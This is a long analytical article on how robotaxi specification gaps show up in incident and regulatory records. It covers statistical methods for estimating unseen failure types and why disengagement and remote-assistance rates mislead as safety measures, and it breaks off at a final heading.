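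Head Topics' *Waymo*, a Spanish-language summary of a CNN investigation, reports an earlier case from 2025, in which a passenger in Austin climbed out of a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater. Anyone who followed up on this case could have asked, months before the recall, what the cars were designed to do when they reached floodwater.

Most drivers know not to enter water when they can't tell how deep it is. They look for the kerb or lane markings under the surface, watch what happens to the car in front, or turn round. A design might lack this norm, for example because it has no category for standing water or because it treats water only as a reason to slow down, never to stop.

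OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis in U.S* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's monitor of AI incidents, says the system failed to "properly detect and stop for" flooded roads. This stated cause does not establish whether the car detected the water. If it did and still failed to stop, that would point to a missing or badly ranked rule. To find out, an analyst would need to know what the car had registered on the road ahead and whether it began to slow before it reached the water.

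Federal crash reports are an uncertain source of evidence about floods. The reporting order requires an impact with another road user or property, and water is arguably neither, so a report is most clearly required when floodwater carries a car into something. A car that gets through a flooded underpass and keeps driving generates no report, even though it reveals the same specification gap.

In California, a car that stalled in floodwater in an active lane would count as an immobilization because someone would have to retrieve it. If none of the form's four codes applied, the company would have to describe what happened, so the report on a single flooded car would be more informative than the report on a car stuck at a fire.

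A summer without incidents is weak evidence that the software now handles water, because of the restrictions on driving in bad weather. Routing around work zones creates the same problem.

### Fire engines, tape and hand signals

San Francisco firefighters report notable problems on an "unusual occurrence" form. The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2022) describes one from April 2022. Engine 12 was heading east on 17th Street just after 4 a.m. with its lights and sirens on. A refuse truck had stopped in its lane to collect rubbish. The author would normally have driven round the truck, but a driverless Cruise car approached in the opposite lane and stopped directly beside the truck. The engine then had to rely on the truck's driver to clear the way.

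California law requires drivers to pull to the right and stop for an emergency vehicle, so the Cruise car may have been following the written rule. But it broke the norm against stopping where you would block the only gap. The firefighter's report is unusually good evidence because it describes what would normally have happened, as well as the time, the street and the position of each vehicle. The firefighter knew what good driving called for, which company reports rarely include.

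Complaints accumulated as the fleets grew. In January 2023, city officials told the Utilities Commission that automated cars were interfering with traffic and transit, and asked for "further restraint and demonstrated improved performance" before any expansion (Fortune, 2023). That August, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a slide deck from the City and County of San Francisco, noted that Cruise did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted. According to the slides, a fire can double in size in one minute.

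Later examples are more varied, and SFMTA described several in its comments on the DMV's draft rules. In one, firefighters arriving at an overturned car near a freeway on-ramp found as many as five or six automated vehicles stopped close by. They could not tell whether the vehicles would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. A human driver who stops at a crash nods or switches off the engine to let the crew know the car will stay put. The DMV's earlier draft would have required an outside indicator for much the same purpose, but the department dropped the requirement after the industry objected.

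Police motorcyclists clear a motorcade's route at speed with whistles, gestures and shouts. A driver who sees one of them point at the kerb pulls over and stays there until the whole motorcade has passed. SFMTA wrote that automated vehicles did not reliably understand such commands, so the police had to park a motorcycle in front of each one. The cause could be a missing rule about how long a command lasts, or a failure to recognize the gesture.

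In March 2026 a Waymo got stuck while trying to make a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until police moved the Waymo by hand, according to CarPro. A careful driver would not start a turn there without being sure of finishing it. An official told CBS News that responders had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that the blockage was not believed to have affected any patient.

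In Dallas, a Waymo blocked responders for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion while a remote worker asked an officer for identification, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). People move for a fire crew before asking questions. The identity check is sensible because it is meant to stop strangers from directing the company's cars, but someone needed to decide that letting emergency crews through takes priority over it. If nobody did, the gap was in the instructions for remote staff, and new driving software would not close it.

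Zoox has had this problem too. It recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 after one failed to identify smoke and drove into an active emergency, according to Engadget. Human drivers treat smoke across a road as a reason to stop even when they can't see what is burning. *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Cause Emergency Disruptions and Traffic Chaos* (2026), an entry recorded by the OECD's monitor that same month, describes Waymo malfunctions that caused accidents and severe congestion "during major events" and names San Francisco and Miami among the affected cities. Local drivers avoid the streets around a big event when the crowd is about to leave, or follow whoever is directing traffic. But this entry too is AI-generated and combines several kinds of incident, so it is useful only as a lead to the police and traffic logs for those days.

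### What the official reports would have contained

The table applies California's 2026 immobilization rule and the current federal crash order to these events, wherever and whenever they happened. It leaves out disengagement and system failure reports, which would have captured almost none of them because commercial driverless cars are exempt from both. (If Cruise was driving under a testing permit on 17th Street, it would have had to report a disengagement only if safety required someone to switch the system off.)

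| Event | Unwritten norm | Immobilization report? | Federal crash report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout | Take your turn or get out of the way | Only for cars that people retrieved from active lanes | No |
| San Antonio flood | Stay out of water if you can't judge its depth | Yes, if the car got stuck in an active lane | Only if the car struck something |
| Cruise car beside a refuse truck | Don't close the only gap | No, if the car later drove on by itself | No |
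| Cars around an overturned vehicle | Keep back, and show that you will stay still | Only if a human had to drive or retrieve them | No |
| Motorcade | Stay put until the procession has passed | No | No |
| Austin ambulance | Don't start a turn you may not finish | Yes, if police had to drive the car out of the lane | No |
| Dallas explosion | Move first and ask questions later | Only if a human had to drive or retrieve the car | No |
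| Zoox car and smoke | Stop when smoke hides the road | Only if the car then got stuck in a lane | Only if it struck something |
| Congestion at major events, July 2026 | Keep clear of departing crowds | Only for cars that people had to move | Only for the accidents |

### What CNN counted

CNN's June 2026 investigation is the largest public collection of such events. Its reporters reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos, according to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site. They found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency workers or drove into flooded streets. Head Topics' summary also lists incidents involving red lights, wrong-way driving, active crime scenes and ignored emergency closures.

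CNN also examined about 1,200 crashes that Waymo reported from January 2025 to April 2026. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in most of them, and no crash in which it did appear to be at fault led to an injury classed as serious. A fleet can have a good crash record and still often break unwritten rules, because breaking them mostly delays other people.

Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it had cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half. The small fraction is a reasonable response to the concern that a typical ride is dangerous, though CNN's count can include only incidents that somebody recorded. It is less relevant to finding specification gaps, because a few well-documented cases may be enough to reveal a missing rule.

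The "hundreds" of incidents are also not a count of gaps, because many probably share a cause and others may come from misreadings or from human drivers' mistakes. "Allegedly" refers to lawsuit claims that no court has tested.

### Who notices and who complains

Public records overrepresent busy places. The incidents that San Franciscans had reported by January 2023 were concentrated downtown, at junctions and on streets with transit or bicycle routes, according to the paper by the California State Assembly. Those streets are harder to drive on, but they also have more robotaxis and more witnesses, and the reports alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. A car that stalls for an hour in a quiet neighbourhood may annoy only one resident, who doesn't report it.

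Bystander reports also overrepresent events that last. When a car blocks a bus for 15 minutes, a whole queue of people has time to record it, but a car drives over a fire hose in about two seconds. Even long stops mostly go unreported. Lightsource counted only 20 complaints to 311 about Waymos impeding traffic on the evening of the blackout, compared with 1,593 stops between noon and 11 p.m. The comparison is rough because many of the stops bothered nobody, but an analyst who can match individual events across two such lists can estimate how many events both lists missed.

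Waymo's name appears most often partly because it does most of the driving. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. A smaller company with a worse design could appear in far fewer videos. Bystanders also have to know whose car they saw. San Francisco's online form, *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, asks for the company but accepts a description or licence plate instead.

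Some witnesses have their own interests. Labour unions worried about drivers' jobs supplied most of the public comment at the March hearing. A lawyer who tracks cases against automated vehicles described on CBS News how a Waymo entered a crime scene in Atlanta. Their accounts may be accurate, but they need a second source, ideally one with a timestamp.

Independent reports of the same problem are stronger evidence than a long list of complaints. Officials from San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymos were "freezing" at incidents, according to a summary by AI Directory. Austin police said the cars often ignored officers' hand signals, as San Francisco police had reported through SFMTA. A single broken sensor is unlikely to explain complaints from two police forces more than a thousand miles apart, but weak gesture recognition could explain them as well as a missing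 rule could. San Francisco officials also described "backsliding" after earlier improvements, and the city's fire chief said the cars now frequently blocked station exits. If so, a later software release may have undone a fix, and the dates of the complaints could help identify which release.

### What San Francisco asked the DMV to change

SFMTA sent its comments on the draft reporting rules on December 18, 2025, two days before the blackout. It warned about cars that wait for remote help without counting as immobilized, a problem that resembles what happened in the blackout. It also listed disaster planning among the subjects it had no time to address, because the DMV had allowed only two weeks for comments.

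Several of the agency's requests would have added information from outside the companies to the official record. The agency did not trust companies to judge when their cars were interfering with an emergency, so it urged the DMV to consider how information from emergency agencies could make immobilization reports more complete. It also wanted companies to report every citation from an automated camera, including those for speeding, running red lights and parking in transit lanes, which would have given the state a source like Austin's bus cameras.

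SFMTA also asked for monthly counts of the calls from emergency workers that companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes or longer. After waits of up to 90 minutes in San Francisco, it wanted a standard for how quickly staff must reach a stranded car. It also asked that every car towed from a public street because of an immobilization or system failure count as immobilized. Response times would show how much a gap affects other people, which matters when a company decides which gap to close first, although they would not show why a car had stopped.

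The agency did not necessarily oppose ending disengagement reports, but it called the definition of a system failure "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the one it replaced. It asked to see the reporting templates, which it believed the DMV meant to show only to manufacturers, and regretted that the department was moving away from publishing data for independent researchers. The loss of published data may matter most for finding gaps, because outsiders can match a firefighter's report with a company's only if they can read the company's report.

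## How to estimate how many gaps remain unseen

An analyst who has sorted a few hundred events into types of specification gap can also infer something about the gaps that have not appeared yet. If every type on the list has turned up a dozen times, the list probably includes most of the gaps that produce records. If most types have turned up only once, many more probably remain unseen.

Statisticians can quantify this intuition using methods from codebreaking and from counting animals. The estimates are useful, but they depend on assumptions that often don't hold for robotaxi fleets.

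### Types that appear once

Suppose an analyst has 400 events, all coded as specification gaps, and puts two events in the same type if one repair would have prevented both. (*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, by Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026, suggests a similar definition, in which a failure counts as new if existing fixes would not have dealt with it.) The events fall into 90 types, of which 36 appear once and 12 twice.

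The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next event belongs to none of the 90 types. Alan Turing devised it while breaking Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It divides the number of types that appear once by the number of events:

36 ÷ 400 = 0.09

This works because we can treat any event on the list as if it had only just happened. Its type would be new if none of the other 399 events shared it, which is true of 36 events. So 9 per cent of the events would have been new to someone who knew all the others, and the next event should be about as likely to be new.

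*STADS* (2018), a paper that applies the method to software testing, cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is less than 1 divided by the number of events. With 400 events, the typical error is therefore less than five percentage points. This bound covers the worst case, but it is still a reason not to treat an estimate of 9 per cent as very different from 7 or 11.

The 9 per cent is a share of recorded events. If 50 events a month enter the records, four or five of the next month's events should be of types not on the list. Even if the company repaired all 90 types, every repair held and nothing else changed, events would still occur at about 9 per cent of the old rate.

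### How many types are missing

Good–Turing gives the chance of meeting a new type but not the number of types still missing. Anne Chao, an environmental statistician, published a lower bound for that number in 1984. It also uses the types that appear twice:

36² ÷ (2 × 12) = 54

The derivation assumes, falsely, that all types are equally common, so that each appears λ times on average in 400 events. For rare events, the numbers of types that appear zero times, once and twice are then in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of types seen twice divided by the number seen once is therefore λ/2. Here it is 12/36, so λ is 2/3. The number seen once divided by the number never seen is λ, so the number never seen is 36 ÷ (2/3), or 54.

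In reality, some types are much rarer than others, and the missing ones tend to be the rarest, so 2/3 is too high an average for them. A lower λ would give more than 54 missing types, which is why Chao's figure is a lower bound.

The two estimates are consistent. If 54 missing types together have a 9 per cent chance of producing the next event, each has a chance of one in 600. But the same 9 per cent could also come from 5,400 types with a chance of one in 60,000 each, and the 400 events might look much the same.

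The bound is also sensitive to chance. If eight types rather than 12 had appeared twice, it would be 81, and if 16 had, it would be about 40. The 90 known types account for about 91 per cent of events but, taking the bound at face value, at most 63 per cent of all types (90 out of 144).

### Two lists of the same events

If two organizations record the same kind of event, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many events both of them missed. Suppose a company's records list 40 stops at emergency scenes, the city's records list 25, and 10 are in both. The city recorded a quarter of the company's 40 stops. If it recorded a quarter of all the others too, its 25 are a quarter of the total:

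40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different stops between them, so about 45 are in neither. Biologists use the same method, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to count animals that they mark, release and trap again.

A few clerical errors matter when the overlap is this small. If firefighters write down the wrong street for three of the ten shared stops and the analyst fails to match them, the estimate rises from 100 to 143.

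The method also assumes that an event's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. The estimate is too low when the same visible events are more likely to appear on both lists. Suppose that 200 stops happened, 50 on busy streets and 150 on quiet ones. The company records 30 of the busy-street stops and 10 of the others, and the city records 20 and 5. Even if they record stops independently on each kind of street, about 12 stops will appear on both lists, nearly all from busy streets. The formula gives 40 × 25 ÷ 12, or about 83, which is less than half the true number. The estimate is also too low when one list feeds the other, as when a city dispatcher calls the company's hotline about a stopped car and the company logs the call.

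The estimate is too high when events on one list are less likely to appear on the other. A company's log of requests for help records events in which the car detected a problem, while firefighters may complain mostly about cars that detected nothing and drove on. If 100 events happened and the lists of 40 and 25 share only four, the formula gives 250. If they share none, it gives no finite answer.

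Two lists alone do not show which error is present. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, repeats a warning that neither independence nor an equal chance of being recorded can be tested directly. A third list helps, as *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* shows. Two lists of breast cancer cases, from a screening programme and from medical meetings, gave an estimate of 958 cases, but pairing each list with a laboratory registry gave only 766 and 814. Comparison with the registry showed that cases on the screening list were less likely than others to be on the meetings list. Pooling those two lists and comparing the result with the registry gave an estimate of about 803.

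For robotaxis, a third list could come from complaints to the city or from the fire department's own forms. News reports are a doubtful choice. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 75 publicly documented incidents involving automated vehicles with California's mandatory collision records. One of its comparisons gave a kappa of 0.062, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

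All three lists can also miss the same events. If a vehicle drives over a fire hose and nobody notices, the event will appear on none of them, and adding a fourth list that depends on witnesses will not help.

### Where real fleets break the assumptions

Good–Turing and Chao's bound assume that events are independent draws from an unchanging population. If an analyst added all 1,593 of Waymo's stops from the San Francisco blackout to the list of 400 as examples of one known type, the estimated chance of a new type would fall from 9 per cent to 1.8 per cent (36 ÷ 1,993), even though the blackout revealed almost nothing about other gaps. Koopman's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* contrasts people, who react to dark signals in varied ways, with computer drivers, which do not react independently of one another. Counting the whole blackout as one event corrects for this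 dependence.

The way the analyst divides events into types matters even more. Suppose a second coder groups 20 of the 36 single events into ten pairs, perhaps because one rule about closed lanes would cover both a closed ramp and a gap between cones. There are now 16 types that appear once and 22 that appear twice. Although the events are the same, the estimated chance of a new type falls from 9 to 4 per cent, and the lower bound on missing types falls from 54 to about 6.

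Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same sensitivity in recordings from wearable motion sensors. They divided the recordings into 14 kinds of situation, then 44, then 78, and each time a larger share of the data fell into kinds with too few examples. With a still finer division, that share reached about 95 per cent. An analyst should therefore set the rule for defining types before counting, and also report the result under at least one other reasonable rule.

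Software releases change the population being sampled. Li and colleagues point out that if the chance of a failure can change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, past draws give no information about future ones. No estimate based on earlier records could have accounted for the August 2025 release that led Waymos to pass stopped school buses.

Repairs can raise the Good–Turing estimate even as the cars improve, if the estimate is recalculated from recent events only. When a company closes its most common gaps, those gaps stop producing events, so new types make up a larger share of the events that remain. Analysts therefore need to calculate the estimate separately for each major version and read it alongside the total number of events and the distance driven.

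Weighting can sometimes account for a move to a new city. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the tests and the eventual use differ in a known way. If work zones make up three times the share of driving in the new city, each work-zone event counts three times. But weighting can't account for trams if the old city had none.

Gaps that leave no record are the hardest problem. Li and colleagues consider an automatic detector that misses some failures, and their guarantee holds only if every true failure has at least a minimum chance of being reliably checked. To meet that condition, a robotaxi company would need people to review randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving, including those where the car reported nothing unusual. A reviewer would then have some chance of seeing the car cross the hose. A company that reviews only flagged events has no basis for estimating how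 many others it misses.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used two imaginary worlds to explain why rare situations matter so much. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a company tests for a billion miles. The worlds differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are. The table adds Good–Turing figures calculated from Koopman's numbers.

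| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear during testing | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1 per cent |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is new | Close to 0 | About 99 per cent |
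| Distance between surprises after repairing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and a thousand perfect repairs make the car about 1 per cent better. A company could not tell which world it was in from its overall rate before the repairs, but it could tell immediately by counting the types of gap that had appeared only once.

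Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when many types of event, each negligible on its own, together make up a large share of all events. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, warns that with such a distribution, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never produce an acceptably safe vehicle. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which he co-wrote, adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than any company could afford.

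Whether driving has such a tail is an empirical question. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on his 2018 slide, but he has since become more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that many rare situations are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, but a car has to wait for the worker to turn the sign round. Since ordinary things combine in a practically unlimited number of ways, he thinks companies cannot find all the combinations by collecting more data, and that they have tacitly admitted this by relying on remote assistants.

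The argument's main weakness is that it assumes each kind of surprise needs its own repair. A driver who has never seen a fire hose across a road can still apply a general rule about not driving over equipment that emergency workers are using. If each repair covered a thousand of Koopman's 100,000 surprises, his second world would be equivalent to his first.

The main question is therefore how far repairs generalize, and the evidence so far is mixed. Koopman doubts that retraining always fixes even the situation it was meant for, and cites the failed attempt to train Waymos on Austin's school buses. He also notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, which weakens the most general rule, to slow down and ask for help when something is strange. However, the share of Motional's remote interactions that involve static obstacles fell steeply, which suggests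 that a few general improvements covered many different objects.

### Unknown scenarios under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. A company has to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the evidence has to come from statistical testing. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating this risk.

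Researchers on automated driving have mostly estimated the completeness of collections of traffic scenarios, not of lists of failures. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) accept that one can always find a new type of scenario. They treat scenario types like picture cards in cereal packets and estimate how many packets a collector has to open to get a full set.

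*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) builds on this by adding an imaginary category with a chosen frequency. It calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs before every category, including the imaginary one, has probably appeared. A dataset of that size should contain every category more common than the imaginary one, but the method gives no assurance about rarer categories.

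By the same calculation, if each of the 54 missing types in the invented example has a one in 600 chance of appearing in any event, the analyst needs about 4,200 more events to be 95 per cent sure of seeing them all. If there are instead 5,400 missing types, each with a one in 60,000 chance, the analyst needs nearly 700,000 more events.

A claim of full coverage may apply only to situations already in the data. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from a set of highway recordings and, under certain conditions, reached 100 per cent coverage of the situations in those recordings. The paper left the completeness of the recordings to future work.

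An analyst who recalculates the estimate every month and stops when it looks good will tend to stop on a lucky month. In 2026, Li and colleagues published an upper bound on the chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure, which remains valid however often the tester checks it. They tried it on records of about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10 per cent. Neither they nor Pal and colleagues, who also used hospital data, tested their methods on vehicles.

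### What an analyst may claim

An analyst could reasonably report from the 400 events that about one in eleven of the next recorded gap events will be of a new type, provided the software, cities and recording method stay the same. The analyst could add that at least 54 types are probably missing, or about six under the broader coding rule. This large difference belongs in the main finding because it shows how much the estimate of missing types depends on the coder.

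These estimates do not show that the company has found 91 per cent of its gaps, or that 54 remain. Nor does the 9 per cent measure danger, since the next new type of failure might be a car that waits too long at a car wash or one that pulls away with someone underneath. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure does, and that no sample can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

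According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), companies are expected under ISO 21448 to monitor whether the risk they estimated at release was accurate. An analyst can easily check the 9 per cent prediction in the same way, by recording it and then coding the next 100 events under the same rule. About nine should be new. If 20 are, the estimate was almost certainly too low, or the fleet has changed. If none are, the chance that the next event is new could still be up to 3 per cent under the 3/*N* rule.

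A company that claims to have found nearly all its gaps can support the claim with very little data: the number of events, the number of gap types seen exactly once, the number seen exactly twice, the rule for separating types, and the software versions covered. None of this reveals where or why its cars fail, so withholding it as a trade secret would be hard to justify.

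## Why event rates mislead as measures of safety

Most people read these records to learn how safe the cars are, not to find specification gaps. They usually count some kind of event and divide by the miles driven. Campaigners, reporters and companies have done this with disengagements, requests for remote help and crashes. Crash rates are much more informative than the other two, but cars with a very low crash rate can still have many specification gaps.

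### Miles per disengagement

Dividing a company's test miles by its disengagements gives a score that seems to improve as the cars do. In 2019 Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. Zoox averaged about 1,700. Tesla reported a single autonomous trip that year, 12 miles around its headquarters in Palo Alto, with no disengagements. This made its score infinite, but by the 3/*N* rule, 12 miles without a disengagement show only that the true rate is probably below one disengagement every four miles.

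The last reports led to a sharper dispute. In February 2026, an advocacy group used them to criticize Nuro, which supplies the driving software for Uber's planned robotaxis. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
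| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

The group's headline says that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention, which treats an average as a limit. If disengagements happen at random, once every 646 miles on average, about a third of the stretches between them are longer than 700 miles.

The same figures would make Zoox three times as good as Waymo, a conclusion that Consumer Watchdog does not draw. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its score is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. The group also quotes a RAND report's conclusion that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate safety. By that standard, none of the distances in the table is long enough to show that a car is safe.

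Nuro's fall is too large to blame on chance, but it does not describe the robotaxi that worried Consumer Watchdog. The reporting period ended on November 30, 2025, and Nuro says it began autonomous testing for the robotaxi programme in December. In late October, people were still driving the test cars by hand, according to a company spokesperson in Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Consumer Watchdog repeated its criticism in *Uber License to Kill* (2026), part of its campaign against a ballot measure that Uber had filed, but that document also quotes a law professor, Bryant Walker Smith, as saying in January that the prototype had started testing "last month". The 244 disengagements must therefore have come from other Nuro vehicles. Those vehicles may have run related software, so the disengagements are still relevant, but less directly than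 the headline implies.

Nuro does not appear to have answered the criticism in public. A week after the press release, Nuro claimed in a letter to Markey that it had driven over 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads with no at-fault incidents, which does not explain why disengagements became more frequent. In November 2026, Nuro and its partners began testing the robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in four cities south of San Francisco, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). The company needed a state permit for these tests, but the permit does not explain what went wrong in 2025.

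### Equal fleets with unequal scores

Two fleets that drive equally well can have very different disengagement rates if they drive on different roads. In an invented example, each fleet drives 100,000 miles and disengages once every 20,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles in the city.

| | Freeway miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 4.5 + 10 = 14.5 | About 6,900 |
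| Fleet B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.5 + 90 = 90.5 | About 1,100 |

Fleet A looks six times better. If fleet B's engineers halved its disengagement rate on both kinds of road, B would clearly be the better fleet, but its score would only rise to about 2,200, less than a third of A's.

A change of routes can also distort one company's trend. If fleet A reduced its freeway share from 90 to 57 per cent, its score would fall about as steeply as Nuro's did, even if the cars drove no differently. Nuro may have changed its routes this way, or its software may have got worse.

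The route problem also affects the close 2019 result. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs such as Mountain View and on freeways. Cruise could therefore have driven better than Waymo and still scored slightly lower because its streets were harder.

The obvious correction is to calculate a separate rate for each type of road. This was impossible with California's old reports, because companies gave the road type for each disengagement but not how many miles they drove on each type.

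### Drivers, thresholds and permits

For years before it ended the reports, the DMV warned against using them to compare companies. When it released the 2019 figures, a spokesman said that permit holders had different goals and tested in different ways, places and conditions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list several such differences in a guide to safety arguments written for a UK defence laboratory. Most of them can change a company's event rate without any change in the driving.

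Event rates depend partly on what companies choose to report. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some companies left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. They also cite simulations by Waymo in which about one in five of the reported manual takeovers would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing. A company that reported only that fifth would show one-fifth as many manual takeovers as a company that reported them all, even with identical cars and drivers. Companies also choose how uncertain the software must be before it hands back control. Raising that threshold makes automatic disengagements rarer, but the car may just be continuing in situations where it would previously have handed back control.

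Test drivers also differ in how readily they take over. A cautious driver takes over at every badly parked van, while a driver who has spent months in the car lets it steer around the van. That trust is partly justified, because the driver has learned what the car can do, but it may also be partly inattention, which lowers the disengagement rate while making the test more dangerous.

The score can also influence drivers directly. Chris Urmson, then Aurora's chief executive, said that judging a company by its disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because test drivers feel pressure and hesitate to switch the system on. A driver who leaves it off at a difficult junction keeps that junction out of the record and loses only a few hundred feet of autonomous driving. Aurora's cars drove only 13,429 of their 39,729 test miles autonomously in 2019. Nothing suggests that the company was protecting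 its score, but with so much manual driving, the choice of when to engage the system can determine which streets the score covers.

The same pressure could make a driver wait another second before taking over. Near a fire hose, that delay could lead to a burst hose. Even if nothing breaks, each takeover a driver avoids to improve the score means one fewer description of a possible specification gap.

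A company's score could also fall as it succeeded, because the reports excluded driving under deployment permits. Suppose a company drives 9 million miles on familiar streets, disengaging once every 50,000 miles, and 1 million miles in new areas, disengaging once every 5,000. It has 380 disengagements and a score of about 26,000. If it then moves its driving on familiar streets to a deployment permit, only the new areas remain in the reports, and its score drops to 5,000. Waymo's score of 19,234 similarly leaves out its commercial service, which probably includes much of its most reliable driving.

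Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, wrote in early 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service. Cruise's later history supports him. Its disengagement score improved by 134 per cent in 2019, but in October 2023 a gap became apparent in the specification of what a car should do after hitting a person, a situation that almost never arises in ordinary test drives.

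### What the reports were still good for

Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in automated vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous". Companies complained that the number lacked context, but in his view they did not explain the circumstances of each disengagement as fully as the rules required. Pete Kelly, an automotive analyst, wanted policymakers to define more clearly when a test driver should take over and to require fuller descriptions. The state has since abolished the reports that both wanted to improve.

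McPherson's argument is persuasive because the score's faults mostly affect comparisons between different companies or testing conditions. They matter less when one company tests in the same places and gives its drivers the same instructions. Even when conditions change, a large enough change in the score should be explained. Apple's average rose from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a single year, more than a change in its drivers' caution could plausibly explain, although the company also drove far fewer miles and may have dropped its harder routes.

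The fall in Nuro's score also deserved an explanation, so Consumer Watchdog was right to raise it. Anyone can look for one in the archived reports, starting with whether the 244 disengagements came from a few cars or the whole fleet. The score could not show that, but it did give the public a reason to check.

### Fewer requests for help

A falling rate of remote-assistance requests can mean that the cars drive better, or that they are more often confidently wrong. Both can happen at once. In an invented example, a fleet encounters 1,000 unusual obstacles a month, before and after a software update:

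| | Requests help | Handles it correctly alone | Carries on wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 200 | 790 | 10 |
| After the update | 50 | 920 | 30 |

Requests fall by 75 per cent, and most of the drop is real progress because the cars now handle 130 more obstacles correctly without help. But they also make three times as many unprompted mistakes. A company that publishes only the first column can truthfully announce a large improvement without disclosing the extra mistakes. If investors or regulators rewarded a low request rate, companies would have a reason to make their cars request help less often.

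The mix of roads also distorts this rate. Waymo wrote to Markey that its requests per mile had fallen, but it had added freeway rides three months earlier, and freeway miles probably produce fewer requests than city miles. Some of the recent decline could have come from the added freeway miles.

Waymo claims that the raw number of requests is not material and also that it is a trade secret "related to the performance of our ADS". These claims are hard to reconcile, though perhaps not impossible. A rival with its own request data might learn something from Waymo's number, while a newspaper would probably use it to rank companies. But if so, the number is informative to people who have the context, and publishing it with some of that context would be better than withholding it.

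The strongest case for publishing the rate of remote-assistance requests is that it helps show how much the service depends on people. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day so that it can schedule enough staff. After the San Francisco blackout, an official deciding how many robotaxis a city can handle would want to know the normal number of requests per hour and the maximum that the staff can answer. The request rate is useful for that decision even if it is worthless for comparing the driving of two companies.

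A company could make its rate of remote-assistance requests much harder to misread by also publishing the number of mistakes reviewers found in randomly chosen stretches of unassisted driving. If an update reduced requests by making the cars overconfident, a rise in those mistakes would reveal it.

### Injury crashes compared with human drivers

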